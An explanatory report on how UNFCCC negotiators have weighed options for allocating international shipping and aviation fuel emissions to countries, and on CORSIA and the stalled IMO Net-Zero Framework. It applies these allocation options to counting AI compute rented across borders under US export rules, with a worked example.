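# Options for allocating international bunker fuel emissions to countries under the UNFCCC, applied to computing power rented across borders

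## International bunker fuels and the list of eight options

International bunker fuel is fuel sold to ships or aircraft engaged in international transport. The carbon dioxide from burning it does not count towards any country's emissions total, because the member states of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), known as Parties, have never agreed how to allocate it. In 1996 the convention's secretariat listed eight options for the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), the UNFCCC body that handles questions of method. SBSTA kept five of them and has repeatedly discussed the subject since without choosing one. In November 2025, according to the UNFCCC's *Chronological development under the SBSTA*, it postponed the matter again, to June 2026.

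AI computing power crosses borders in a similar way. The chips may be in one country, belong to a company from a second and run for a customer in a third. A government that wants to count computing power by country has to choose among the three, much as the climate negotiators had to choose among ports, flags and shipowners.

### National totals and the fuel outside them

Each Party compiles an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions by source. The sum is its national total, to which its targets apply. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, for instance, industrialised and former Eastern bloc countries (Annex I Parties) agreed to cut their collective emissions by about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, and each could decide which parts of its economy would deliver its share. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) described the system this way in its 1999 report on aviation. Targets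 give a government a reason to cut emissions counted in its national total, but that reason doesn't extend to emissions left out of it.

Most emissions are easy to assign to a country. Emissions from a cement works count in the country where it is located. Emissions from road fuel count in the country where the driver bought the fuel, even if the car then crosses a border. Emissions from domestic flights count in the country where the flights take place. For international flights and voyages, governments estimate the emissions from fuel sold in their country but report them separately from the national total.

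Shipping emissions are hard to allocate because a single ship can have ties to many countries. The UNFCCC secretariat's *Detailed Information on Electricity Trade and International Bunker Fuels* (1996) describes an industry in which the company that owns a ship, the companies that own that company, the flag state, the management firm and the crewing agency are all in different countries, and the crew comes from several more. Charterers and sub-charterers based somewhere else may be paying for the voyage. According to the same paper, Panama and Liberia together registered 28.5% of the world's cargo-carrying capacity in 1995, yet neither was among the nineteen largest owner countries of 1992. Greece and Japan, the two largest owners, held 28.1%. The fuel is also hard to assign to a country. It can make up more than half of a ship's operating costs, so operators buy it wherever price and schedule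 suit, and much of it is burned on the high seas, outside any country's territory.

Aircraft have closer ties to a state, since many airlines began as national carriers. By the mid-1990s privatisation and mergers were loosening those ties, and owners often registered planes in one country for economic reasons and leased them out in another. As a result, the fuel taken on by a country's airlines could differ from the fuel taken on in that country. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, estimated that in 1993 airlines registered in the United Arab Emirates took on 0.30 million tonnes of fuel, while all airlines together took on 1.38 million tonnes in the Emirates. Either figure could be used to measure the Emirates' part in world aviation.

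The term "bunkers" comes from energy statisticians, who faced this problem before climate negotiators did. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Allocation and Control of Emissions from Bunker Fuels* (1994) explains that UN statistical recommendations applied the term to fuel for any transport operator working partly or wholly outside a country's territory. This included warships, fishing vessels and, strictly speaking, lorries and trains that cross a frontier. In theory, a country recorded fuel its own registered carriers bought abroad as an import, and fuel it supplied to foreign carriers as something like an export. In practice, statisticians recorded every delivery to international transport as bunkers and ignored what carriers bought abroad. Allocation by the carrier's nationality, as in the theory, and by place of sale, as in the practice, later became competing options on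 the climate negotiators' list.

The UNFCCC secretariat's *Methodological Issues* (1996) put 1990 emissions at 435 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 from international aviation and 441 Mt from international shipping, each about 2% of the world total. The aviation figure is 138 Mt of fuel multiplied by 3.155 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, and the shipping figure matches 140 Mt of marine fuel at 3.15. With world emissions of about 26,000 Mt, both shares are closer to 1.7% than 2%, and the fuel estimates are uncertain. For ships in 1990, UN statistics gave just under 100 Mt of fuel, with China and Russia among the countries missing, while an oil industry body gave 150 Mt. For aviation, the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options* gives a share of only 1.3%, based on later International Energy Agency data. The 1990 evidence probably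 doesn't support an estimate more precise than 1% to 2% for each sector.

Bunker fuel is very unevenly spread across countries, a political problem that averages hide. The Netherlands, with the port of Rotterdam, reported bunker emissions for 1990 equal to about 24% of its own CO2. The United States reported twice as many tonnes, but they came to less than 2% of its own emissions. According to the 1994 paper, sales statistics implied that bunker fuel would add more than 50% to the emissions of some smaller countries with major harbours and airports.

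The UNFCCC's *Information on greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and maritime transport* (2005) gives later figures, for Annex I Parties in 2002. Aviation and shipping emissions were almost equal, at 205 and 204 Mt of CO2-equivalent, each equal to about 1.2% of the reporting countries' national totals. Aviation emissions had grown by about 48% since 1990 (the secretariat thought complete Russian data might lower that figure), while shipping emissions had stayed roughly level. Shares varied between countries as widely as in the earlier count, with shipping fuel equal to almost 27% of the Dutch total and aviation fuel to almost 10% of the Swiss total. The figures leave out Parties outside Annex I, and of the roughly 100 reports from those Parties that the secretariat had processed, only 55 contained any bunker data. Because the 2002 figures are more than twenty years old, they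 are a better guide to which countries are exposed than to how much the two sectors emit now.

### From six options to eight

Before the convention's own institutions existed, an Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee did the preparatory work. Its members agreed that inventories should cover bunker fuels in some form, and asked the interim secretariat to work out policy options with ICAO and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. The resulting paper, dated 14 January 1994, contained the first list, which had six options for allocating the emissions: to the country where the fuel is sold; to the same country, but in a separate account; to the country of the transporting company; to the country where the ship or aircraft is registered; to the country of destination of the cargo or passenger; or to their country of origin.

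The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's secretariat also suggested three criteria for judging the options. One was whether to treat transport fuel like other fuel. In the secretariat's view, this meant assigning the emissions to the country responsible for the economic activity, which pointed to the options based on the company or the register. The others were whether the country assigned the emissions could do anything effective about them, and whether reliable data would exist. The secretariat acknowledged the limits of such criteria, writing that all the options "raise concerns of one kind or another" and that many of these concerns were political and economic. It suggested that the committee could accept the separate reporting of bunkers for the time being and leave the rest to the Conference of the Parties, the convention's governing body.

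A United Nations record of the committee's recommendations shows that it did pass the question on. In 1995 the Conference of the Parties, at its first session, adopted decision 4/CP.1, which asked SBSTA and the Subsidiary Body for Implementation to address both the allocation and the control of bunker emissions, taking account of work at ICAO and IMO, and to report back at the second session. SBSTA asked the secretariat for an options paper, and the secretariat responded with two documents, dated 25 and 26 June 1996. The first contains the list of options and a set of test questions, and the second goes through the options separately for aircraft and ships because the two industries work differently.

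In plain words, the eight options of June 1996 assign the emissions as follows:

1. To nobody. Countries go on reporting bunker emissions separately, outside their totals.
2. To all Parties, in proportion to their national emissions.
3. To the country where the fuel is sold.
4. To the carrier's country, meaning the nationality of the transporting company, or the place where the ship or aircraft is registered, or the country of the operator.
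5. To the country that the ship or aircraft leaves, or the one where it arrives, or to both in shares.
6. To the country where the passengers or cargo set out, or the one where they end up, or to both in shares.
7. To the country the passengers come from, or the country of the cargo's owner.
8. To the country in whose national space the emissions occur.

Several of the eight options contain alternatives, so the list holds fourteen rules. The secretariat put an asterisk next to options 5 to 8, which it considered "less practical because of data requirements or inadequate global coverage". Since 1994, the separate account had become "no allocation", the company and register rules had merged into option 4, and the two cargo and passenger rules had more or less merged into option 6. Options 2, 5, 7 and 8 were new.

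The eight test questions are easy to confuse with the eight options, though the matching number is a coincidence. The UNFCCC secretariat asked of each method:

- Could the country control the emissions that the method assigns to it?
- Could anyone produce the necessary data with enough precision?
- Does the method follow the "polluter pays" principle, under which whoever causes the pollution bears the cost?
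- Is it equitable?
- Does it cover all international emissions?
- Does it work for all greenhouse gases?
- Should it apply to both aviation and shipping?
- Does it give a suitable basis for projecting future emissions?

The secretariat did not weight these questions or score the options against them, so they serve as a checklist but don't determine which option is best. Some are also hard to answer. Applying "polluter pays" requires identifying the polluter, and the European Commission acknowledged in a survey reported by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency that this was not always clear. The polluter might be the passenger, the importer or exporter of the cargo, the airline or shipping company, or the firm that sold the fuel.

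The options differ in how well they handle gases other than CO2. CO2 emissions can be calculated from the mass of fuel burned, regardless of who burns it or where. Nitrogen oxide emissions from aircraft depend on the engine, the phase of the flight and the altitude, and the IPCC had estimated their indirect warming effect as roughly equal to the direct effect of aircraft CO2. Fuel sales records therefore work well for CO2 but poorly for nitrogen oxides, while a rule based on actual flights could in principle handle both.

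The secretariat also considered precedent. It pointed out that existing rules assigned emissions from road fuel to the country of sale and those from cement to the country of production, and that no sector had a method tied to individual people or goods. That counts against options 6 and 7. The same two documents covered electricity trade, where one country generates power and another uses it, and the secretariat saw two workable rules. Either the generating country counts all the emissions, or the consuming country counts those from its imports using data from the exporter, because an importer has no obvious way to work them out alone. The choice could matter a good deal, since Denmark's adjustment for imported power changed its 1990 CO2 figure by about 12%. Electricity is arguably closer to rented computing power than shipping is, because in both cases the machinery stays where it is and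 only the product travels.

Under any of the options, Parties would also have to decide whether the allocation applied from some future date or went back to 1990, the reference year. A country whose airports had grown rapidly since 1990 could meet its goal under one choice and miss it under the other.

### The cut to five in December 1996

SBSTA discussed the list at its fourth session, in Geneva from 16 to 18 December 1996. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on UN environmental talks, reported that the United States and New Zealand asked for fewer options and that Russia urged further work with other international organisations. The disagreement it recorded was over option 1, no allocation, which a draft conclusion treated as a "priority". Trinidad and Tobago, for the Alliance of Small Island States, proposed deleting that language, the European Union objected, and the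 delegates agreed on wording under which the option would be "considered".

Paragraph 55 of the UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice* (1997) records the outcome. SBSTA based its further work on options 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. To option 1, "no allocation", it added a clause about recognising the international community's responsibility for bunker fuels, so that leaving the emissions unallocated would not have to mean that no one was responsible for them. It also divided the subject into adequate inventories, the allocation of emissions, and options for controlling them.

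SBSTA gave no reason for dropping the other three options. If it had followed the secretariat's asterisks, it would have kept options 1 to 4, but it dropped option 2 and kept options 5 and 6, which were both marked as less practical. The Danish agency later wrote that SBSTA discarded option 7 because of its heavy data requirements. That is plausible, since option 7 needs all the data option 6 needs, plus the origin of each passenger and the owner of each cargo. But that objection came from the secretariat, and SBSTA did not say it agreed. SBSTA also kept option 6, although there was no system for collecting its data either. Delegates were evidently willing to accept some difficulty over data for a rule they found attractive on other grounds.

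### Option 2: a share for everyone

Option 2 needs less information than any other rule that allocates the emissions at all. If $B$ stands for the world's bunker emissions, $E_i$ for the national emissions of country $i$ and $E$ for the sum of all countries' national emissions, then country $i$ takes on

$$b_i = B \times \frac{E_i}{E}$$

and its total grows by the fraction $B/E$, which is the same for everybody. With the secretariat's rounded figures each country adds about 2% for aviation and another 2% for shipping. With the unrounded ones the two together come to about 3.4%.

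Option 2 would add the same percentage to every country's national emissions, but the tonnes allocated to a country could differ greatly from the bunker emissions it reported. The Netherlands emitted about 174 Mt of CO2 at home in 1990 and reported 40.6 Mt from bunker fuel, but it would take on only about 6 Mt. The United States, with 5,013 Mt at home and 83 Mt from bunkers, would take on about 169 Mt, twice what it reported. Austria, which has no coast, would take on about 1 Mt from shipping. The UNFCCC secretariat acknowledged that the rule might distort the inventories of landlocked countries and of small countries with sizeable ports. The Danish agency noted that the rule would benefit countries such as France, Sweden and Switzerland, whose hydroelectric and nuclear power keeps their national emissions, and therefore their share of bunker emissions, low.

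The rule would change little for a country with a percentage target. If the allocation also applied to the base year, every country's ratio of current to base-year emissions would change by the same factor. If bunker emissions rose from 3.4% to 5% of national emissions, each country's target would become about 1.5% harder to meet, regardless of how much its own ships and airlines emitted.

Spreading emissions this evenly is also the main weakness of option 2. If a country with 1% of world emissions saved 100 tonnes of fuel emissions from ships calling at its ports, its own total would fall by one tonne, and the other 99 would come off other countries' totals. The secretariat was more hopeful, noting that because the rule ties emissions to no particular activity, it leaves the choice of control measures open and may encourage governments to act together. The Danish agency judged that option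 2 fails the polluter-pays test and raises "fundamental equity considerations". This seems the most likely reason the option disappeared, though no delegate is on record as saying so. Applied to computing, the formula would assign every country a share of the chips that customers rent across borders, in proportion to the chips it already counts, even if nobody there rented any.

### Option 8: emissions in national space

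Option 8 has the stronger precedent, because emissions from factories and power stations are ordinarily counted where they occur. By the same rule, an aircraft would count as a German source while it was over Germany. But the data would be hard to assemble, because somebody would have to match each aircraft's or ship's fuel consumption to its route, and preferably to its type as well, and then divide the route at every border. A country beside a busy strait or under a busy air corridor would also take on emissions from traffic that never stops there and that it may have little power to influence.

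The decisive objection to option 8 was that it would leave many of the emissions unallocated, because they occur on or above international waters. The secretariat concluded that the option was not feasible for either sector. A second rule could have allocated the rest, but any rule able to allocate the high-seas part of a voyage could allocate the whole voyage, so option 8 would add little.

Option 8 was rejected for ships and aircraft because it would leave out emissions on and over the high seas. That objection does not apply to data centres, which so far are in some country's territory, so counting chips by national space would leave almost nothing out. It would not settle whether the host country is the right one to assign the emissions to.

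## Computing power rented across borders: who could be counted

Companies get computing power for AI, or compute, by buying chips or renting time on someone else's. A buyer has exclusive use of the newest hardware, but must pay for the buildings and replace the chips as better ones come out. Renting costs little up front, and the customer can add capacity when demand rises. According to the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, most organisations outside the leading AI developers rent from cloud providers.

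Some of the leading developers rent too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, reported in early 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic did not own the vast majority of the compute they used. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. (The World Bank lists OpenAI among the companies that buy their chips, but elsewhere in the same chapter it describes OpenAI as relying on cloud providers.)

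A count could be based on any of four parties. The host country is where the data centre stands. The operator is the company that runs the chips, and the tenant is the company that rents computing power from it. The end user is the person or firm that receives the result, such as a chatbot's answer.

Supplying rented computing power often involves several companies. One may own the building, another the chips, and a third may handle security. Outside investors may own part of the hardware. A company that rents computing power can also rent it out to others. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft does this with some of the compute it rents from smaller AI-focused cloud companies. The large cloud companies also sell access to models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, so an end user may have a contract with the cloud company but not with the model's developer.

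Because these parties can be in different countries, a data centre's location is a poor guide to who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) calculated each country's share of AI supercomputers by location, but cautioned that location doesn't necessarily determine who uses the machines, since many are available through the cloud. Epoch AI counts chips by owner, so it assigns rented chips to the cloud company. As of early 2026, it did not track which country the chips were in. Neither dataset shows how much compute each country's tenants use.

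### Why governments might want national accounts

One reason is that governments could use data on AI supercomputers to judge their competitiveness and plan electricity grids, as Pilz and colleagues suggest. These uses require different counts. A grid planner needs to know what is running in the country, whoever the customer is. A minister who wants to know how much compute the country's companies can use must also count what they rent abroad. That could be a lot, because most countries rely heavily on US cloud services, according to the World Bank.

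A government may also want to limit how much compute other countries get. The United States set such limits in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. The rule changed little for the United States and eighteen allies and partners. BIS kept its existing strict controls on countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Every other country received the same allocation of advanced chips. BIS would count each licensed export against the destination's allocation and refuse further licences once the allocation was used up.

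The allocation was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) in total for 2025 to 2027. TPP is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the cap as 50,000 chips per country. That is 15,800 TPP per chip, roughly the rating of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The US government could double the allocation of a country whose government gave it suitable security assurances.

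The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that the country allocation excluded chips belonging to companies the bureau had vetted, called validated end users. Each company in one class of validated end users had a separate allowance in each country, rising to 5,064 million TPP in 2027. A single company could therefore install more than six times the host country's allocation without using any of it.

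Another class of validated company was open only to firms headquartered in the nineteen favoured places, and its limits were based on nationality. These firms could put at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the nineteen, and at most 7% in any one country outside them. Firms headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of their computing power there.

The rule also covered some tenants. A company in one of the nineteen places that received chips without a licence had to certify that it would get permission before renting out enough compute for customers from elsewhere to train a model using 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. BIS placed no new restrictions on end users' access to models through applications or programming interfaces. The rule therefore contained a count by host country, limits based on the operator's headquarters and a restriction based on the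 tenant's headquarters, each for a different purpose.

These limits were never tested in practice. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office dated 12 May 2026, found that the rule was still legally in effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that BIS formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026. The Diffusion Rule is therefore good evidence of how a government might design national compute accounts, but little evidence of whether they would work.

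The rule that replaced it gives much more weight to the tenant. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, traces the earlier policy to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations, a position it reaffirmed in 2014. A company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in a third country. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the new rule is meant to close this route.

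An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a subsidiary registered elsewhere doesn't avoid the requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, the same rule also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS saw a risk of diversion there.

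International agreements on AI could also need national accounts. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published a draft agreement that would limit the size of AI training runs and have countries gather their chips in declared, monitored facilities. The host country is the natural choice to declare a facility because its inspectors can visit it. It is less clear who should answer for a training run by a foreign tenant there. A limit on the size of each run could apply in any country without national totals. But if an agreement gave each country a quota of compute, its members would have to decide whose quota a rented chip counts against.

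None of these US rules draws on the UNFCCC's options for bunker fuel emissions. The comparison between bunker fuel and rented computing power is only an analogy, and it is easiest to follow with a single set of figures.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator with headquarters in country O owns 10,000 identical AI chips through a subsidiary registered in country S. The chips are in a data centre in country H. If every chip ran all year, they would provide 87.6 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. They actually run for 80 million chip-hours, about 91% of the maximum.

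Two tenants rent this compute. A company from H takes 30 million chip-hours, and one headquartered in country T takes 50 million. The second tenant uses 30 million of its chip-hours to train a model, which the data centre then delivers to T, and 20 million to answer queries from users in T and in a fifth country, U.

| Tenant's country | Use | Who receives the result | Chip-hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
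| H | The company's own work | The company | 30 million |
| T | Training a model | The tenant, in T | 30 million |
| T | Answering queries | Users in U | 12 million |
| T | Answering queries | Users in T | 8 million |

All of the second tenant's traffic reaches H from the tenant's own servers in T. A user in U sends a question to T, the servers there pass it to the data centre in H, and the answer returns the same way. The data centre's operator can see that a customer in T is using its chips, but it can't tell from the traffic that 12 million chip-hours are serving people in U.

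The example leaves out resellers, outside investors and differences between chips. It measures use in chip-hours rather than installed chips because the same chip can work for the tenant from T in the morning and for the company from H in the afternoon. In this respect, chip-hours resemble tonnes of fuel. The Diffusion Rule's country allocation counted installed chips, which is more like counting ships.

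Under the US rules, the data centre's effect on H's allocation would have depended on the operator's status. At 15,800 TPP each, the 10,000 chips come to 158 million TPP. If H had been one of the capped countries and the operator had no special status, the chips would have used a fifth of H's allocation. If the operator had been a validated company from one of the nineteen favoured places, they would have used none of it, but the operator would have needed about 143,000 comparable chips worldwide to stay within the 7% limit.

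Under the November 2026 rule, the important figure is the second tenant's 50 million chip-hours. This is five-eighths of the total, equivalent to about 6,250 chips or 99 million TPP, which is eight times the threshold. If T were China, an exporter who knew of the arrangement would need a licence to ship the chips, even if neither H nor O was restricted.

### Domestic and international use

Bunker fuel needs an allocation rule only because it is international, so applying the same idea to compute requires a test of which chip-hours are international. In the example, a chip-hour is international if the tenant is from a country other than the host country. The 30 million chip-hours that the company from H rents are therefore domestic, while the 50 million that the tenant from T rents are international and need allocating.

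The test could have compared the host country with the operator's headquarters instead. All 80 million chip-hours would then be international, because every chip belongs to a group based in O. The extra 30 million would be work that a company from H did on chips in H. But inventories count a flight between two airports in the same country as domestic, even if a foreign company owns the aircraft. The tenant test is closer to that practice, although it also depends on a company's nationality, which is harder to determine than an airport's location.

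A reseller could change the result even if no chips moved. Suppose a company from H rented the 50 million chip-hours from the operator and then rented them on to the tenant from T. The operator's contracts would show only customers from H, and international use would appear to fall from 50 million to zero. The same would happen if the tenant from T signed through a subsidiary in H. Checking each customer's ultimate parent, as BIS now does, would catch the subsidiary but not the reseller. To catch the reseller, someone would have to follow the contracts to the last company that rents the compute.

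If a company such as Google trains a model on its own chips abroad, there is no tenant in the ordinary sense. To include such work, the test would have to treat the company as its own tenant. Google divides its compute between its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers, and Epoch AI finds it quite unclear which kind of use is largest at the big cloud companies.

Climate inventories have had similar trouble separating domestic from international fuel. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, only 12 of 32 Annex I Parties reported CO2 from domestic aviation for every year from 1990 to 1999, and 16 reported it from international aviation over the period. Countries also had difficulty separating military from civil fuel. European agencies hoped to improve the figures by using a database of actual flights to calculate the fuel used on each kind of route.

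No comparable record exists for rented compute. The World Bank describes country-level data on chips, data centres and cloud use as scarce, partly because companies guard the information and have no common reporting standard. Trade statistics may not be a good substitute. Recorded US exports of cloud computing and data storage were $8.3 billion in 2023, about 4% of the revenue of the three largest US cloud providers. Much of the rest must be sales within the United States, but some may be foreign subsidiaries' sales to local customers, which would not appear as US exports.

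Better records would not settle what counts as one country. The Danish agency asked whether a flight between two EU members should be domestic in the EU's own inventory, since the EU had ratified the Kyoto Protocol as a bloc. The same flight would be international in both members' inventories. A German company renting chips in Ireland would raise the same question. The agency also found that many countries left administered overseas territories out of their national inventories, although the reporting guidelines called for including them.

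Estonia keeps backups of important government data in a "data embassy", a facility in Luxembourg with servers that Estonia owns. The World Bank reports that the two countries agreed to give the facility the same rights as a conventional embassy. If Estonia kept AI chips there on the same terms, a count by location would assign them to Luxembourg unless the rules made an exception.

The Danish agency pointed out that one allocation option, counting all aviation fuel in the country where it is sold, removes the need to separate domestic from international sales. Likewise, if H counted every chip-hour run in H, its total would be 80 million whoever the tenants were. Countries need to separate domestic from international use when they leave international use out of national totals, or when a different rule assigns it to another country.

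## No allocation: a separate entry outside national totals

Option 1, no allocation, is the current rule. Governments report bunker emissions in a separate entry and exclude them from their national totals. UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport* lists three sets of instructions for doing this: the IPCC's inventory guidelines, the reporting guidelines for Annex I Parties (decision 24/CP.19) and the reporting rules of the Paris Agreement (decision 18/CMA.1), which also cover developing countries.

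If Dutch ports had sold twice as much marine fuel in 1991 as in 1990, the separate entry would have risen by about 36 Mt. The national total would have stayed the same, so the Netherlands would have been no further from any target.

Separate reporting began as a stopgap chosen by the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee. The IPCC guidelines then advised governments to keep bunker fuel out of their national totals as far as possible. Early reporting was incomplete. By 1996, according to the UNFCCC secretariat, 22 Parties had supplied estimates, but only eight had separated aviation from shipping. Of the nine former Eastern bloc countries, only Bulgaria and Poland had reported anything, and then only for their base year. Many governments were compiling their first inventories, so the gaps don't prove that they neglected this entry in particular, but they had little to gain from improving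 a figure that didn't count towards their national totals.

The boundary between the national total and the separate entry matters because a government that wrongly records fuel for domestic flights as international lowers its national total without saving any fuel.

### Responsibility for unallocated emissions

The UNFCCC secretariat warned in June 1996 that leaving the emissions unallocated would not remove the need to control them. They would still come under Article 4.2 of the convention, in which Annex I Parties undertake to limit their emissions. Governments would have to decide how far to control emissions from ships and aircraft, whether to use voluntary measures, taxes or standards, and who was ultimately responsible. ICAO and IMO could help, but they cannot take on targets under the convention because they are not Parties to it.

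IMO cannot enforce its own rules either. Its conventions have legal force only through its member states, although the secretariat noted that states with about 98% of the world's tonnage had accepted the most important ones. Since 1981, ICAO had set limits on nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new aircraft engines. Both agencies therefore had experience of setting technical standards that most of the world followed, but not of limiting CO2.

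Under Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol, as quoted by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, Annex I Parties "shall pursue limitation or reduction" of bunker emissions, working through ICAO for aviation and IMO for shipping. The article contains no figure or deadline, unlike the protocol's targets for emissions inside national totals.

Progress was slow. The Danish agency reported that by 2003 ICAO's Assembly had not agreed on any new measure aimed at greenhouse gases. Transport & Environment (2009), a clean-transport campaign group, complained that almost twelve years of studies and discussions had produced no binding measure from either agency. IMO adopted the first binding measure, mandatory energy-efficiency rules for ships, in July 2011. According to Third World Network, a number of member states had strongly objected to the rules or voted against them. ICAO adopted its main climate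 measure, an offsetting scheme for airlines, in 2016.

### CORSIA, the offsetting scheme for airlines

Under the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), when emissions on the routes covered exceed a baseline, the airlines must together pay for emission cuts elsewhere equal to the excess. The scheme doesn't limit how much an airline may emit. For 2024 to 2026, the baseline is 85% of the 2019 level. The scheme covers a route only if the countries at both ends take part, which is voluntary in this phase.

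ICAO calculates what share of the covered emissions is above the baseline. If $E$ is the year's emissions on covered routes and $B$ is the baseline for those routes, the share is

$$G = \frac{E - B}{E}$$

ICAO's *CORSIA Annual Sector's Growth Factor (SGF)* (2025) reports that in 2024, when 126 states took part, emissions on covered routes were 361.2 Mt against a baseline of 305.5 Mt. That leaves 55.6 Mt to offset and makes $G$ about 0.154. Every airline multiplies its own covered emissions by $G$, before any deduction for approved low-carbon fuels. An airline that emitted 1 Mt on these routes must buy and cancel about 154,000 units, each representing a tonne of CO2 that a project elsewhere has avoided or removed. The state to which the airline is attributed calculates this requirement, but the airline's emissions do not enter that state's national total.

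The common factor makes the scheme simple but weakens the reward for cutting emissions. Suppose an airline with 1% of the covered emissions saves 100 tonnes of CO2. The total to be offset falls by 100 tonnes, but at the 2024 figures the airline's own requirement falls by only about 16. The other 84 come off its competitors' requirements, because the saving lowers $G$ for everyone. Option 2, which would share bunker emissions among all countries, has the same flaw. Fuel is expensive, so airlines still have a good reason to save it, but CORSIA adds little further incentive.

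Coverage is partial too. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2025) put all reported emissions from international aviation in 2024 at about 597 Mt, so the covered routes produced roughly 60% of the total, and airlines must offset about 9% of it. The data are much better than the early bunker entries. Uniting Aviation's *Airlines are about to receive their first carbon offsetting requirements* reports that 128 states submitted figures covering 99% of 2024 emissions, and that ICAO estimated the emissions of ten more.

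CORSIA has so far required very little of airlines. ICAO noted in a later newsletter that the factor was not above zero in any year before 2024, so airlines had nothing to offset for 2021 to 2023. They have until January 2028 to cancel their units for 2024 to 2026, and they may struggle to find enough. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), their trade body, expects them to need between 169.5 and 214.8 million units, but its analysis, reproduced in ATC News' *CORSIA* (2026), found only about 43 million available in October 2026.

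ATC News' *ICAO Joins Supporting Alliance for CORSIA EEU Supply* (2026) reports that governments had authorised 72 million offset units by August, up from 40 million at the start of the year, though an authorised unit isn't necessarily ready for an airline to use. The government of the country where the emission cut takes place has to authorise each unit. If it also counted the cut towards its own pledge under the Paris Agreement, two parties would be claiming the same tonne. So although aviation emissions stay outside national totals, the offsets for them depend on adjustments to national accounts.

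### The Net-Zero Framework for shipping

The IMO's proposed Net-Zero Framework would regulate the greenhouse gas intensity of ships' fuel (emissions per unit of energy). The April 2025 draft set a stricter and an easier limit, both of which would have tightened between 2028 and 2035. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that a ship over a limit would have had to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on whether it had exceeded one limit or both. The price for emissions above the easier limit was $380 per tonne, according to Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026).

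As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a ship uses 400 million megajoules in a year, roughly the energy in 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil. Its fuel has an intensity of 93 grams of CO2-equivalent per megajoule and the easier limit is 90. The ship emits 37,200 tonnes, of which 1,200 are above the limit. At $380 a tonne, the charge is $456,000, or about $12 for every tonne the ship emits. (It would also owe something, at a lower price, for missing the stricter limit.)

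This calculation does not depend on the ship's flag, its owner's nationality or the ports it uses. The charge would fall on the ship, and the money would go into a fund to help developing countries decarbonise their shipping. No country's national total would change. Countries still have a lot at stake, because the charge would make oil-based fuels less attractive and the fund would pay only some countries.

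IMO's members approved the draft in April 2025 and were due to adopt it that October. Before the meeting, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported a global fee, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). The members then passed a Saudi motion to put off adoption for a year. IMO (2025) announced that they would use the time to work towards consensus.

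IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026) records that the agency's environment committee set up a working group in the spring and invited further amendments. The group finished in November without an agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations had by then raised a more basic objection, that IMO could not require payments at all under Annex VI of MARPOL, the part of its pollution convention to which the framework would be added.

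On 4 December 2026 the committee ended its next session without reconvening the meeting that could have adopted the framework. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed any mandatory carbon price, while the European Union and some Pacific states supported one, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). The US delegation instead proposed a voluntary reward scheme, with liquefied natural gas among the eligible fuels. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the outcome to a few countries and finds that most supported the framework's core design. IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing the issue at the expense of unity could make it harder to agree on the detailed rules that must follow (Gao, *Global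 shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

The members agreed on an outline for a new legal text, which is weaker than the 2025 draft in several ways. It replaces the two limits with one that would later split in two, but doesn't specify the date of the split or the new levels. It would also let shipping companies invest in decarbonisation projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief points out that some companies might profit from missing their targets, because they could earn a return on these investments. The rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and the first compliance period would start on 1 January 2030. Negotiations resume in April 2027, and Dominguez expects them to deal with the new text, not the old one. According to Carbon Brief, even the new text is not guaranteed to win the majority it needs.

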